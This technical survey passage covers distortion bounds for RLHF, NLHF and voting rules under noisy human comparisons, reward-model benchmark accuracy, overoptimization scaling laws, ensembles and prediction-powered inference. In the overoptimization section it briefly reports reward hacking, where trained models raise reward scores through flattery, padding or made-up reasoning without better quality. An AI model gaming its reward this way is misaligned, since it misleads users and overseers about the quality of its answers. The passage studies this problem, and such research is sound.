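$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,U(x)-s\,U(y).$$

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is not negative, so U(y) is at most β/(4s) = κ times U(x). For β = 5, an answer that wins at least half of its comparisons with another is worth, on average, at least 39% as much as the other.

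The NLHF policy wins at least half of its contests against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value, so its distortion is at most κ, which matches the lower bound. The proof works for every μ, reference policy and limit on the KL divergence. It would also work with another measure of distance, as long as mixing two permitted policies gives a permitted policy.

Borda has worse distortion. Gölz and colleagues used the inequality twice to show that it is at most κ². They also found a population in which an answer c narrowly beats b, which makes up nearly all of the sampled answers. That win decides the Borda score, even though a third answer is worth much more than c.

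Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound for large β to 2κ and proved the same bound for the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head majority votes. They assume that voters submit complete rankings in which the order of any two options follows the Bradley-Terry model.

The proof for Copeland is short. Let w be the winner and b the best option. Either w beats b by majority, in which case b is worth at most κ times as much, or there is an option y that loses to w and beats b. In the second case, w does at least as well against y as b does. Now compare both with an imaginary option that is worth nothing to anyone. The win rate of w against y exceeds that of the worthless option by at most (β/4)·U(w), and the win rate of b exceeds it by at least s·(U(b) − U(y)). Hence

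$$U(b)\ \le\ U(y)+\kappa\,U(w)\ \le\ 2\kappa\,U(w),$$

where the last step holds because w beats y. The second majority vote adds κ to the bound instead of multiplying by it. For Borda, the average opponent takes the place of y.

| β | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

The older bound κ² is the lower of the two for β below about 3.8, so the last entry in the first row uses it. With noiseless rankings, by contrast, Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion under unit-sum values. With noise, an option that is worth nothing to anyone would lose too many comparisons to win.

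A deterministic rule probably can't match maximal lotteries. Alipour and Goyal prove that any such rule using only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 5β/8 for large β, compared with β/2 for the lottery. Their proof uses three options in a cycle with equal rounded margins. The rounded win rates don't distinguish the bad option from the other two, so for one assignment of roles the rule picks it. The best guarantee for deterministic rules in general is still open.

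### How a limit on the policy can hurt RLHF

Borda's bound applies when the policy is unconstrained. When the policy must stay close to the reference policy, it may be unable to reach the answer with the highest reward, and RLHF has to choose among answers whose fitted rewards are wrong.

Gölz and colleagues construct such a case with three answers. For β = 5, these numbers illustrate it.

| | a | b | c |
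|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| Share of wins against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Both a and b usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often. Its few supporters nearly always pick it, while the majority's mild liking for a barely helps a beat c. When users compare a and b directly, a wins 71% of the time. But if c makes up 99% of the sampled answers, comparisons with c largely determine the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a.

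Now suppose that the reference policy gives a and b almost half of the probability each, and c almost none. A limit of about 0.7 on the KL divergence allows the policy to move all its probability onto a or onto b, but not to make c common. RLHF chooses b, although a is worth 6.5 times as much. NLHF uses the direct comparison between a and b and chooses a. With β = 10, a minority of 0.02%, and a value of 0.1 for a among the majority, a is worth 500 times as much as b. The distortion of RLHF therefore grows exponentially with β, while that of NLHF stays at κ.

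This advantage requires that someone has compared a and b. If c makes up 99% of the sampled answers and a and b make up 0.5% each, only one pair in 20,000 consists of a and b. The theorem for NLHF holds with unlimited data, but a real dataset might contain no such pair.

### When comparisons come from the reference policy

The construction depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two distributions are the same. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a fixed range. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

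If comparisons come from the reference policy, the distortion of this version is of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the distortion depends on B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order βB, up to logarithmic factors, in a range of penalty strengths they consider representative. Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly, from 6.9 if some answer is a thousand times as common under one distribution as under the other to 13.8 if it is a million times as common. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes some loss as unavoidable in this case, but moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

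The exponential result is compatible with this because its mismatch is extreme. In the β = 5 example, a reference probability of one in a billion for c would not be small enough. The limit of 0.7 would still let the policy give c with a probability of about 4%, and c is so valuable that this alone would be worth more than b. The published proof sets the reference probability of c below exp(−2e^β), which is about 10⁻¹²⁹ for β = 5. The logarithm B is therefore exponential in β.

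The two papers therefore disagree less about RLHF than their titles suggest. The first allows any mismatch and uses the fitted rewards unchanged, while the second bounds the mismatch and clips the rewards. The second result is more relevant in practice if developers collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. It is less reassuring if they reuse comparisons between other models' answers, some of which the reference policy would almost never give.

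### Which answers people compare with each other

So far, the two answers in each pair were assumed to be independent draws. Without that assumption, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any β, even if the policy can move freely.

The proof builds a long chain of answers in which each beats the one before it but has a lower average value. Three equally large groups of users all value the first answer at 0.33. For the second answer, one group's value drops to zero and the other two groups' values each rise by a little less than half as much. With β = 5, the new values are 0, 0.49 and 0.49. The average falls from 0.333 to 0.325, but the second answer wins 51% of its comparisons with the first, because two groups mildly prefer it and the curve limits the effect of the third group's strong objection. In the next step, the value for one of the groups at 0.49 drops to zero, and the average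 falls to 0.31. The average approaches zero as the chain continues.

If people almost always compare neighbors in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step, and RLHF picks the last and worst answer. Comparing the last answer with the first would show that the last is worse, but such pairs are too rare to influence the fit. The guarantee for NLHF still holds, but the 2κ bound for Borda doesn't apply to RLHF here, because the rewards are in the same order as the Borda scores only if the two answers in each pair are drawn independently.

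Gölz and colleagues see a possible problem here for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with a Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately includes new and highly ranked models in more comparisons. In principle, its top model could be much less useful to the average visitor than another ranked model. The theorem shows only that some way of choosing pairs has this effect, which is not evidence that Chatbot Arena's way does.

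### Plurality and Plurality Veto under noise

The hybrid rules from the worst-case theorems build on plurality and Plurality Veto. Alipour and Goyal show that noise harms these two rules much more than it harms Borda and Copeland.

Plurality can elect a poor option when many good ones split the vote. Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 options. One option, w, has value 1 for 2% of voters and value 0 for the rest, while each of the other 99 has value 1 for the remaining 98% of voters and 0 for the supporters of w. Those supporters rank w first 60% of the time, which gives it 1.2% of all first places. The other options share the rest and get about 1.0% each. Plurality therefore elects w, although every other option has 49 times its total value. In general, the distortion of plurality is at least about half the smaller of m, the number of options, and e^β. For Borda and Copeland, the distortion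 is at most 5.07 when β = 5.

Choosing a random voter's favorite doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each voter values a different favorite at 1 and all of them value a compromise at 0.9. A voter whose choices have little noise almost always names their favorite over the compromise. Each favorite is worth something to only a few people, so the distortion grows in proportion to the number of options.

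Plurality Veto is less sensitive to split votes, but its distortion still grows at least as fast as (β ln m)/6 over a wide range of β. With m = 400 options, the proof covers at least every β between 7.8 and 22.2. In an example with β = 10, half of the voters value the best option b at 0.5 and a few other options, which differ from voter to voter, at 1. The other half value b at 0 and everything else at 0.03. On average b is worth 0.25, ten times as much as any other option.

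Only about 0.15% of voters rank b first, because one half prefer their handful of favorites and the other half see 400 nearly equal options. But more than 0.6% rank it last, because one of the many nearly equal options has to be last and b is slightly more likely to be there than the others. Each of these voters removes a point from b, so it soon has none left. A majority vote would have avoided this mistake, because about 70% of voters prefer b to any given alternative.

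These examples allow any values between 0 and 1 and lack the geometry that the guarantee for Plurality Veto requires. Alipour and Goyal add that Goyal and Sarmasarkar had earlier found a similar weakness in the metric model itself, where noise can make the distortion of Plurality Veto grow with the number of options.

### What this means for the hybrid rules

In the election with 100 options, w has both the most first places and the highest sum of predicted values from its first-place supporters. The rule of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues therefore elects w for every setting of λ, even if the predicted values are exactly right. The rule's published guarantees don't cover this election, because 98% of voters value 99 options at 1 each, which violates the unit-sum assumption, and because voters make mistakes. But the example shows that the rule can't use a good prediction if the first places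 are misleading.

The rule of Berger and colleagues does better if its prediction is right. In the election with 400 options, suppose the predicted option is b and δ is 1/3. Then b gets half of the total weight, and the 70% of voters who prefer b to any given rival can block that rival, so b wins. If the predicted option is not b, then b gets less than 0.1% of the weight and the voters who rank b last can block it, so the rule elects an option worth a tenth as much as b.

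Under this noise model, the fallback that should protect against a bad prediction is the rule's weak point. Borda, Copeland or a maximal lottery would be safer. All three need only pairwise comparisons, and their upper bounds also hold for unit-sum values.

### Values that depend on known features

Bounds that don't grow with the number of options are also possible without noise, if values have a simple structure. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes each option by d attributes and each voter by d weights. The numbers in each list are non-negative and add up to 1. An option's value to a voter is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by the voter's weight for that attribute. Reward models for language models often use a similar assumption, with the attributes taken from the model's internal representation of an answer. If each option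 has a single attribute that no other option shares, the paper's model reduces to unit-sum values.

Plurality still does badly here because its distortion grows with the number of voters or options. A slightly modified rule removes this dependence. For each attribute, it keeps one option that has the most of that attribute, then elects the plurality winner among the options kept.

The rule's distortion is at most d³. Every voter gives some attribute a weight of at least 1/d. Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's weights can be represented as a mixture of options, so the finalist for that attribute has at least 1/d of it. Each voter therefore values some finalist at 1/d² or more. The winner is the favorite finalist of at least 1/d of the voters, so its average value is at least 1/d³, and no option can have an average value above 1. No deterministic rule can have distortion below order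 d².

With d attributes, lotteries achieve order √d if the rule knows the attributes, which is the best possible, and order d if it doesn't. Ignoring constants, √d is 4 with 16 attributes, whereas the unit-sum model's √m is about 32 with m = 1,000 options. The guarantee becomes weak again when representations have thousands of attributes. But adding near-copies of an answer doesn't affect the guarantee, which matters for language models because they can express the same content in many ways.

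Gölz and colleagues allow noisy choices and assume almost no structure in people's values, whereas Ge and colleagues assume linear structure without noise. Linear structure alone would not remove the lower bound κ, because any set of values is linear if each answer has its own feature. But it reduces what a training method has to learn. Aouad and colleagues note that with linear values, the policies that RLHF can reach by varying its penalty depend only on the direction of the population's average weights, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving the penalty.

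Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) extend this in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They summarize everything a model does in deployment as one vector in feature space, and each person's benefit is the dot product of this vector and that person's weights. Maximizing the average benefit therefore requires only the average weights. Their method assumes that developers have already estimated the weights of individuals or groups, which they can't do from anonymous pooled comparisons.

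### Adding an untrusted prediction to noisy comparisons

None of these papers proves a theorem about a rule that receives both noisy comparisons and an untrusted prediction. Gölz and colleagues list as an open question whether a little additional information could overcome their lower bound.

A simple guarantee does follow from their result. Suppose the prediction recommends a policy within the permitted distance from the reference. For each answer, follow that policy with probability p and the NLHF policy otherwise. The mixture is also within the limit, since a mixture of two permitted policies is always permitted. The NLHF part secures at least 1/κ of the best average value whatever the prediction is, so the distortion is at most

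$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/\kappa}\ \text{ if the prediction is right,}\qquad \frac{\kappa}{1-p}\ \text{ if it is arbitrarily wrong.}$$

For β = 5 the two bounds are as follows.

| p | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 1.94 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 12.67 |

Neither bound depends on the number of possible answers. Both assume enough data to know all win rates and a β that is the same for everyone. The circularity objection applies here too. If the prediction comes from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, with one comparison per user, the mixture's distortion is at least 2.53 for some populations.

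An imperfect prediction can still be useful. If its policy reaches a fraction q of the best average value, the mixture reaches at least a fraction pq + (1 − p)/κ of that value. This exceeds the guarantee of NLHF alone whenever q is above 1/κ, which is 39% when β = 5.

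## Measurements of how reward models err

The guarantees for hybrid rules get weaker as the prediction error η grows, so it matters how wrong real reward models are. Developers mostly test these models by checking how often they rank two answers the same way people do, which gives little information about η.

### Agreement with human choices

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models and AI judges on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 language models. They left out ties and measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which a reward model gave the higher score to the answer the person chose, so guessing gets 50%. The best trained reward model reached 66.6%, the best single AI judge 67.7% and a combination of several judges 68.6%.

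The benchmark also has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. Each comes with 32 answers from the same language model. Comparing these answers is closer to what a reward model does in training, where the answers are often very similar.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) moved further away from human votes, which they consider too subjective. For most of the 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that no earlier benchmark had published, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them already.

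*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that most benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, so it adds a private test against human judgements. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on several datasets, including HelpSteer3, which combines the judgements of several annotators.

| Test | Guessing | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 50% | 68.6% | Frick and colleagues |
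| Chatbot Arena votes, later judges | 50% | 69.8% | Lai and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 | 50% | 79.9% | Lai and colleagues |
| Private human judgements | 50% | 81.2% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| RewardBench 2, one of four | 25% | 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 50% | 93.4% | Lai and colleagues |

The last two rows differ less than they appear to, because a judge that gets each pair right 93% of the time, independently, finds the right answer among four about 80% of the time.

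The judges in the 2026 tests were models from 2025, so current ones may do better. But agreement with Chatbot Arena votes had barely risen since 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with 62.7% of votes, compared with 69.8% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Size alone doesn't determine the results either. The top model on RewardBench 2 has only 8 billion parameters, but its developers trained it as a reward model. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 general-purpose models of at most that size to act as judges on four of the benchmark's six subjects. The models' average accuracy was 17–21%, which is worse than guessing.

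### How high accuracy could go

No reward model can agree with everyone if people disagree with each other. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a reward model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability q.

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. If the majority's share of votes, q, is the same for every pair, a reward model can predict at most 79% of individual votes. If people are unanimous on a third of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is only 67%. The best results on Chatbot Arena votes could therefore be close to the limit or about ten points below it. It's impossible to tell which from those votes, because only one person voted on each pair.

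Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, simulated comparisons by adding Bradley-Terry noise to a large reward model's scores. The noisy choice contradicted the scores in 33.6% of pairs, so even an exact copy of that reward model would have an accuracy of only 66.4% on these comparisons.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and counts every mistake equally. Suppose one reward model misranks 30 of 100 pairs, but the answers in those pairs differ in value by only 0.01. Another misranks 10 pairs whose answers differ by 0.9. The second model is more accurate, at 90% against 70%, but choosing answers by its scores loses an average of 0.09 in value per pair, compared with 0.003 for the first.

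Calibration tests use the size of the score differences. A reward model is calibrated if, when it predicts a 73% chance that people will choose an answer, they choose it 73% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If people choose the more popular answer 73% of the time, a model that predicts 73% and one that predicts 99% have the same accuracy, but their Brier scores are 0.197 and 0.265.

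Frick and colleagues report Brier scores for the ranking of the 20 language models. These scores don't show whether the difference in reward between two particular answers is the right size.

RewardBench 2 tests score differences more directly with 102 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct ones. The model with the highest overall score on the benchmark isn't the best on these questions. It gets 81.2, while a model with an overall score of 80.5 gets 90.6.

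Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would not show how strongly people in a divided population prefer one answer to another. In the 25%/75% example, it still ranks the wrong answer first.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

In the most direct test, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label answers from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, trained a separate version of it on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting versions from Chatbot Arena visitors. The original model scored 1178 points on the site's scale and the best version scored 1216, which means the best version would beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

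Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these results. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the types of prompt where each reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit any weak area. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models.

Accuracy also predicts how well a reward model chooses among a fixed set of answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with n = 16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the chosen answers.

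The results were different in reinforcement learning, where the researchers trained a language model with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had a different starting point than the language model, such as another fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. A reward model that works well for training one language model can therefore work badly for another.

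Lai and colleagues trained language models with two AI judges that had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, for example 65.2% and 65.1% on Chatbot Arena votes. The model trained with the first judge kept improving, but the one trained with the second collapsed on mathematics, programming and general tasks even as its reward rose steadily. Across all the judges they used for training, the correlation between accuracy and the final results was only 0.22–0.38.

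Their explanation is that the second judge often made the right choice for a bad reason, such as preferring a comforting answer because it used bullet points. They counted how often a judge was right and also gave a sound reason, with another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, deciding which reasons were sound. This measure had a correlation of 0.92–0.96 with the results. However, they compared only a handful of judges, and the one that caused the collapse also had by far the lowest score. One such outlier can produce a high correlation on its own.

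How well reward models predict individual preferences seems to be harder to test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' rankings on its own benchmark with their rankings in actual use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and two other personalized benchmarks reached at most 0.14. This difficulty matters for hybrid rules that need a separate table of values for each person.

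### Overoptimization

When a language model is trained to maximize a reward model's score, its true quality usually improves at first and then declines, while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, generated 100,000 comparisons from its scores, and trained smaller reward models on them. They then tracked how the "true" score changed as they optimized a smaller model's score.

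Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The fitted curves for the gain in true score are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the noise in people's choices. A higher α makes the initial improvement faster, and a higher β makes the decline start earlier. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

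With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, choosing the best of 10 answers improves the true score by 0.83 standard deviations. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Beyond about 150, choosing from more answers lowers the true score even though the reward model's score for the chosen answer goes up. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

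Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence only amounted to stopping training earlier. It did not improve the true score at the same divergence, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

#### Why quality falls

Random errors alone would not cause a decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. High scores overstate quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

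Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists flattery and made-up reasoning as other ways to raise the score without raising quality.

Such errors may barely lower a benchmark score. Suppose a reward model orders all answers correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers yields a worthless one 1.6% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and 100% with unlimited optimization.

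#### Later measurements

DPO can overoptimize as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits the results of DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of K, the average improvement is at most

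$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the others. The best of N normally distributed values is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the benefit of more data grows very slowly. With p = 0.01, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 2.9σ to 4.2σ.

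The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, treating a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the truth. The peak improvement closely followed the square root of log M, though for the smallest reward models log M itself fitted about equally well. In either case, developers with less data should stop optimizing earlier, and the formula suggests allowing a KL divergence of about log(pM).

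These experiments replace people with a reward model, which may share mistakes with the models trained on its labels. They also leave out the difference between what people choose and what is good for them. But overoptimization also occurs outside this set-up. Frick and colleagues let reward models choose among up to 32 programs and ran the programs to see which worked. Many reward models chose worse programs as the number of options grew.

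### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores. If each has an error with variance s² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k scores has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With c = 0.5, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than 50%. In the Chatbot Arena test, the combination of AI judges was less than one percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

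Ensembles of reward models are more useful for detecting unreliable scores than for averaging them. Suppose three reward models each give one answer 5 points, and give another 2, 3 and 13. The second answer has the higher average, but the disagreement shows that its score is unreliable. Ranking answers by their lowest score puts the first answer ahead. This method fails if the reward models all make the same mistake. If all three give a padded answer 9 points and a better, concise one 6, 7 and 8, the padded answer wins by either method. Shared mistakes are likely when the models were trained on the same comparisons, for example from labellers who tended to prefer longer answers.

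Aouad and colleagues cite several experimental studies in which ensembles or cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. One is by Eisenstein and co-authors, who found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem, in the words of their title. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhu and co-authors that training on cautious estimates can succeed where training on the usual estimates fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers.

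Collecting new comparisons between the language model's current answers can correct shared mistakes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this and retraining the reward model in k rounds would raise the final true score by βd log k, but they did not test it.

### From accuracy to prediction error

None of these benchmarks measures either version of η. The rule of Berger and colleagues uses only the top choice from the reward model's ranking. A reward model that puts the worst of ten answers first and orders the other nine correctly still gets 36 of 45 pairs right, an accuracy of 80%. One that puts the best answer first and reverses the order of the rest has an accuracy of 20% but an η of 0.

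Pairwise accuracy is even less informative for the rule of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. The rule requires predicted values to follow each person's own ranking, so accuracy is 100% by definition, and all the error is in the predictions of how much each person values their favorite.

Estimating η would require a different kind of dataset. For each prompt, the answers should include those that optimization would find, such as the highest-scoring of several thousand samples and the answers of a language model already trained on the reward model. A random sample of users would judge every answer on a scale that is comparable across people. Half of the users could determine which answer is best and the other half how good it is, because the highest average in a sample usually overstates how good that answer is.

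These data would directly show q, the fraction of the best average value that the reward model's choice achieves. In the guarantee for noisy comparisons, a prediction is useful if q is above 39% when β = 5. For unit-sum values, dividing each person's value for their favorite by the total of their values gives the numbers needed for η.

The metric version also needs the distance between the predicted answer ĉ and the best answer x, which nobody can observe. But if people's reported costs behave like distances, the triangle inequality limits it:

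$$\max_v |d(v,\hat c)-d(v,x)| \;\le\; d(\hat c,x) \;\le\; \min_v \big(d(v,\hat c)+d(v,x)\big).$$

Suppose x has an average cost of 1. If one person reports costs of 3 for ĉ and 1 for x, and another reports 1.5 for ĉ and 1 for x, then η is between 2 and 2.5. With a prediction this inaccurate, the hybrid rule would have no better guarantee than a rule that ignores the prediction.

Such a dataset would require many human judgements. With 20 answers and 100 people, each prompt takes 2,000 judgements, so a dataset with as many judgements as the Chatbot Arena benchmark has votes would cover only eight prompts. Many more prompts would be necessary, because the guarantees apply to each decision separately and the average η could be low even if the reward model is badly wrong on a few prompts.

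## Statistical correction of model judgements with a human sample

People can't judge every answer a language model might give, but they can judge a small random sample. Comparing their judgements with those of a reward model or an AI judge gives an estimate of the model's average error, which researchers can subtract from its judgements on a much larger set. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea into a general method for estimating averages and other quantities. Its simplest formula is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

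### Subtracting the average error

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new language model's answers to an old one's. For each pair of answers, let Y be 1 if a person prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be the AI judge's verdict on the same pair.

1. The judge compares N pairs, where N is large.
2. People compare a random sample of n other pairs from the same source, and the judge compares these too.
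3. The developers take the judge's average on the large set and subtract the average of f − Y on the small one.

The estimate is therefore

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big),$$

where the X̃ are the pairs in the large set and the X are those that people also judged. Both sets come from the same source, so the judge's two averages cancel in expectation and only the human average remains. The sets are also independent, so their variances add up:

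$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-Y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

The human labels alone would give an estimate with variance Var(Y)/n. When N is large, adding the judge lowers this variance if the judge's errors vary less than the human labels do.

For example, suppose the judge prefers the new model in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 separate pairs, people prefer the new model 57% of the time and the judge prefers it 63% of the time. The two agree on 80% of these pairs. The judge overstates the new model's win rate by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62% − 6% = 56%.

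The human labels have a variance of 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, and the judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233. The difference f − Y is zero on 80% of the pairs and either 1 or −1 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{0.196}{500}+\frac{0.233}{10{,}000}\approx 0.000416.$$

Without the judge, developers would need about 590 human labels (0.245/0.000416) for the same precision, so the 10,000 AI judgements replace only about 90 human labels.

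### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved the method by adding a weight λ for the judge:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n), \qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

Bars denote averages over the small or the large set. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the plain version. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and λ* gives the lowest variance.

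In the example, the judge and the person disagree on 20% of the pairs. The judge alone prefers the new model in 13% and the person alone in 7%, which accounts for the difference of 0.06. Both prefer it in the remaining 57% − 7% = 50%. The covariance is thus 0.50 − 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.141, and λ* is 0.141/(1.05 × 0.233) = 0.58. The tuned estimate is 0.57 + 0.58 × (0.62 − 0.63) = 0.564, with variance

$$\frac1{500}\left(0.245-\frac{0.141^2}{1.05\times0.233}\right)\approx0.000328.$$

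This is the precision of about 750 human labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.620 | 0.610–0.630 | – |
| People alone | 0.570 | 0.527–0.613 | 500 |
| Plain correction | 0.560 | 0.520–0.600 | 590 |
| Tuned correction | 0.564 | 0.529–0.600 | 750 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval lies entirely above both corrected ones. It reflects only the sampling error in the judge's verdicts, not their bias. More AI judgements would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would make the 500 human labels only as useful as about 770.

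The weight matters most when the judge is mediocre. If people and the judge both prefer each of the two models half of the time, and the number of judged pairs is unlimited, the value of 500 human labels depends only on how often the judge agrees with people.

| Agreement | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 60% | 313 | 521 |
| 70% | 417 | 595 |
| 80% | 625 | 781 |
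| 90% | 1,250 | 1,389 |

Below 75% agreement, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The best judges agree with about 70% of Chatbot Arena votes, so they would fall in this range. At 70%, the best weight is 0.4, which corrects for the overconfidence of yes-or-no verdicts by having the same effect as replacing the judge's 1s and 0s with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

### What the guarantee requires

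A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the judge picks answers at random, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. If the judge is wrong 80% of the time, the best weight is negative, and in the balanced case the judge is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. This guarantee is weaker in small samples because researchers must estimate the weight from the data.

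The human sample has to be random. Suppose the judge overstates the new model's win rate by 0.10 on half of the prompts and by 0.02 on the other half, an average of 0.06. If people label only prompts from the second half, perhaps because they are quicker to read, the correction is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.56. Labeling more of these prompts would narrow the interval but would not remove the error.

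The judge also must not have learned from the human labels that researchers use to correct it. If it has memorized those 500 answers, its errors on them will be much smaller than its errors elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) handles cases where the same labels must both train the judge and correct it. It trains models on some of the labels, measures their errors on the others, and then swaps the roles. This gives more precise results than setting aside part of the labels for training only.

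The method treats the human labels as the truth. If labellers prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the corrected estimate will have the same bias.

### Statistical and worst-case robustness

This protection against a bad judge differs from the robustness of a hybrid rule, which limits the loss in a single decision. A worst-case theorem can apply to five people who rank the answers to one prompt, even if they were not chosen at random. But it requires an assumption about their values, such as that they are unit-sum or given by distances, and the limit on the loss may be very weak.

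Statistical correction needs no assumptions about people's values or the judge's errors. With enough human labels, the estimate can be as accurate as researchers want. But the guarantee applies across many random samples. A 95% interval misses the truth one time in twenty, and nothing limits how bad the resulting decision can be when it does. The guarantee also covers only the estimate, so it doesn't show that the option with the highest estimated win rate has a high value.

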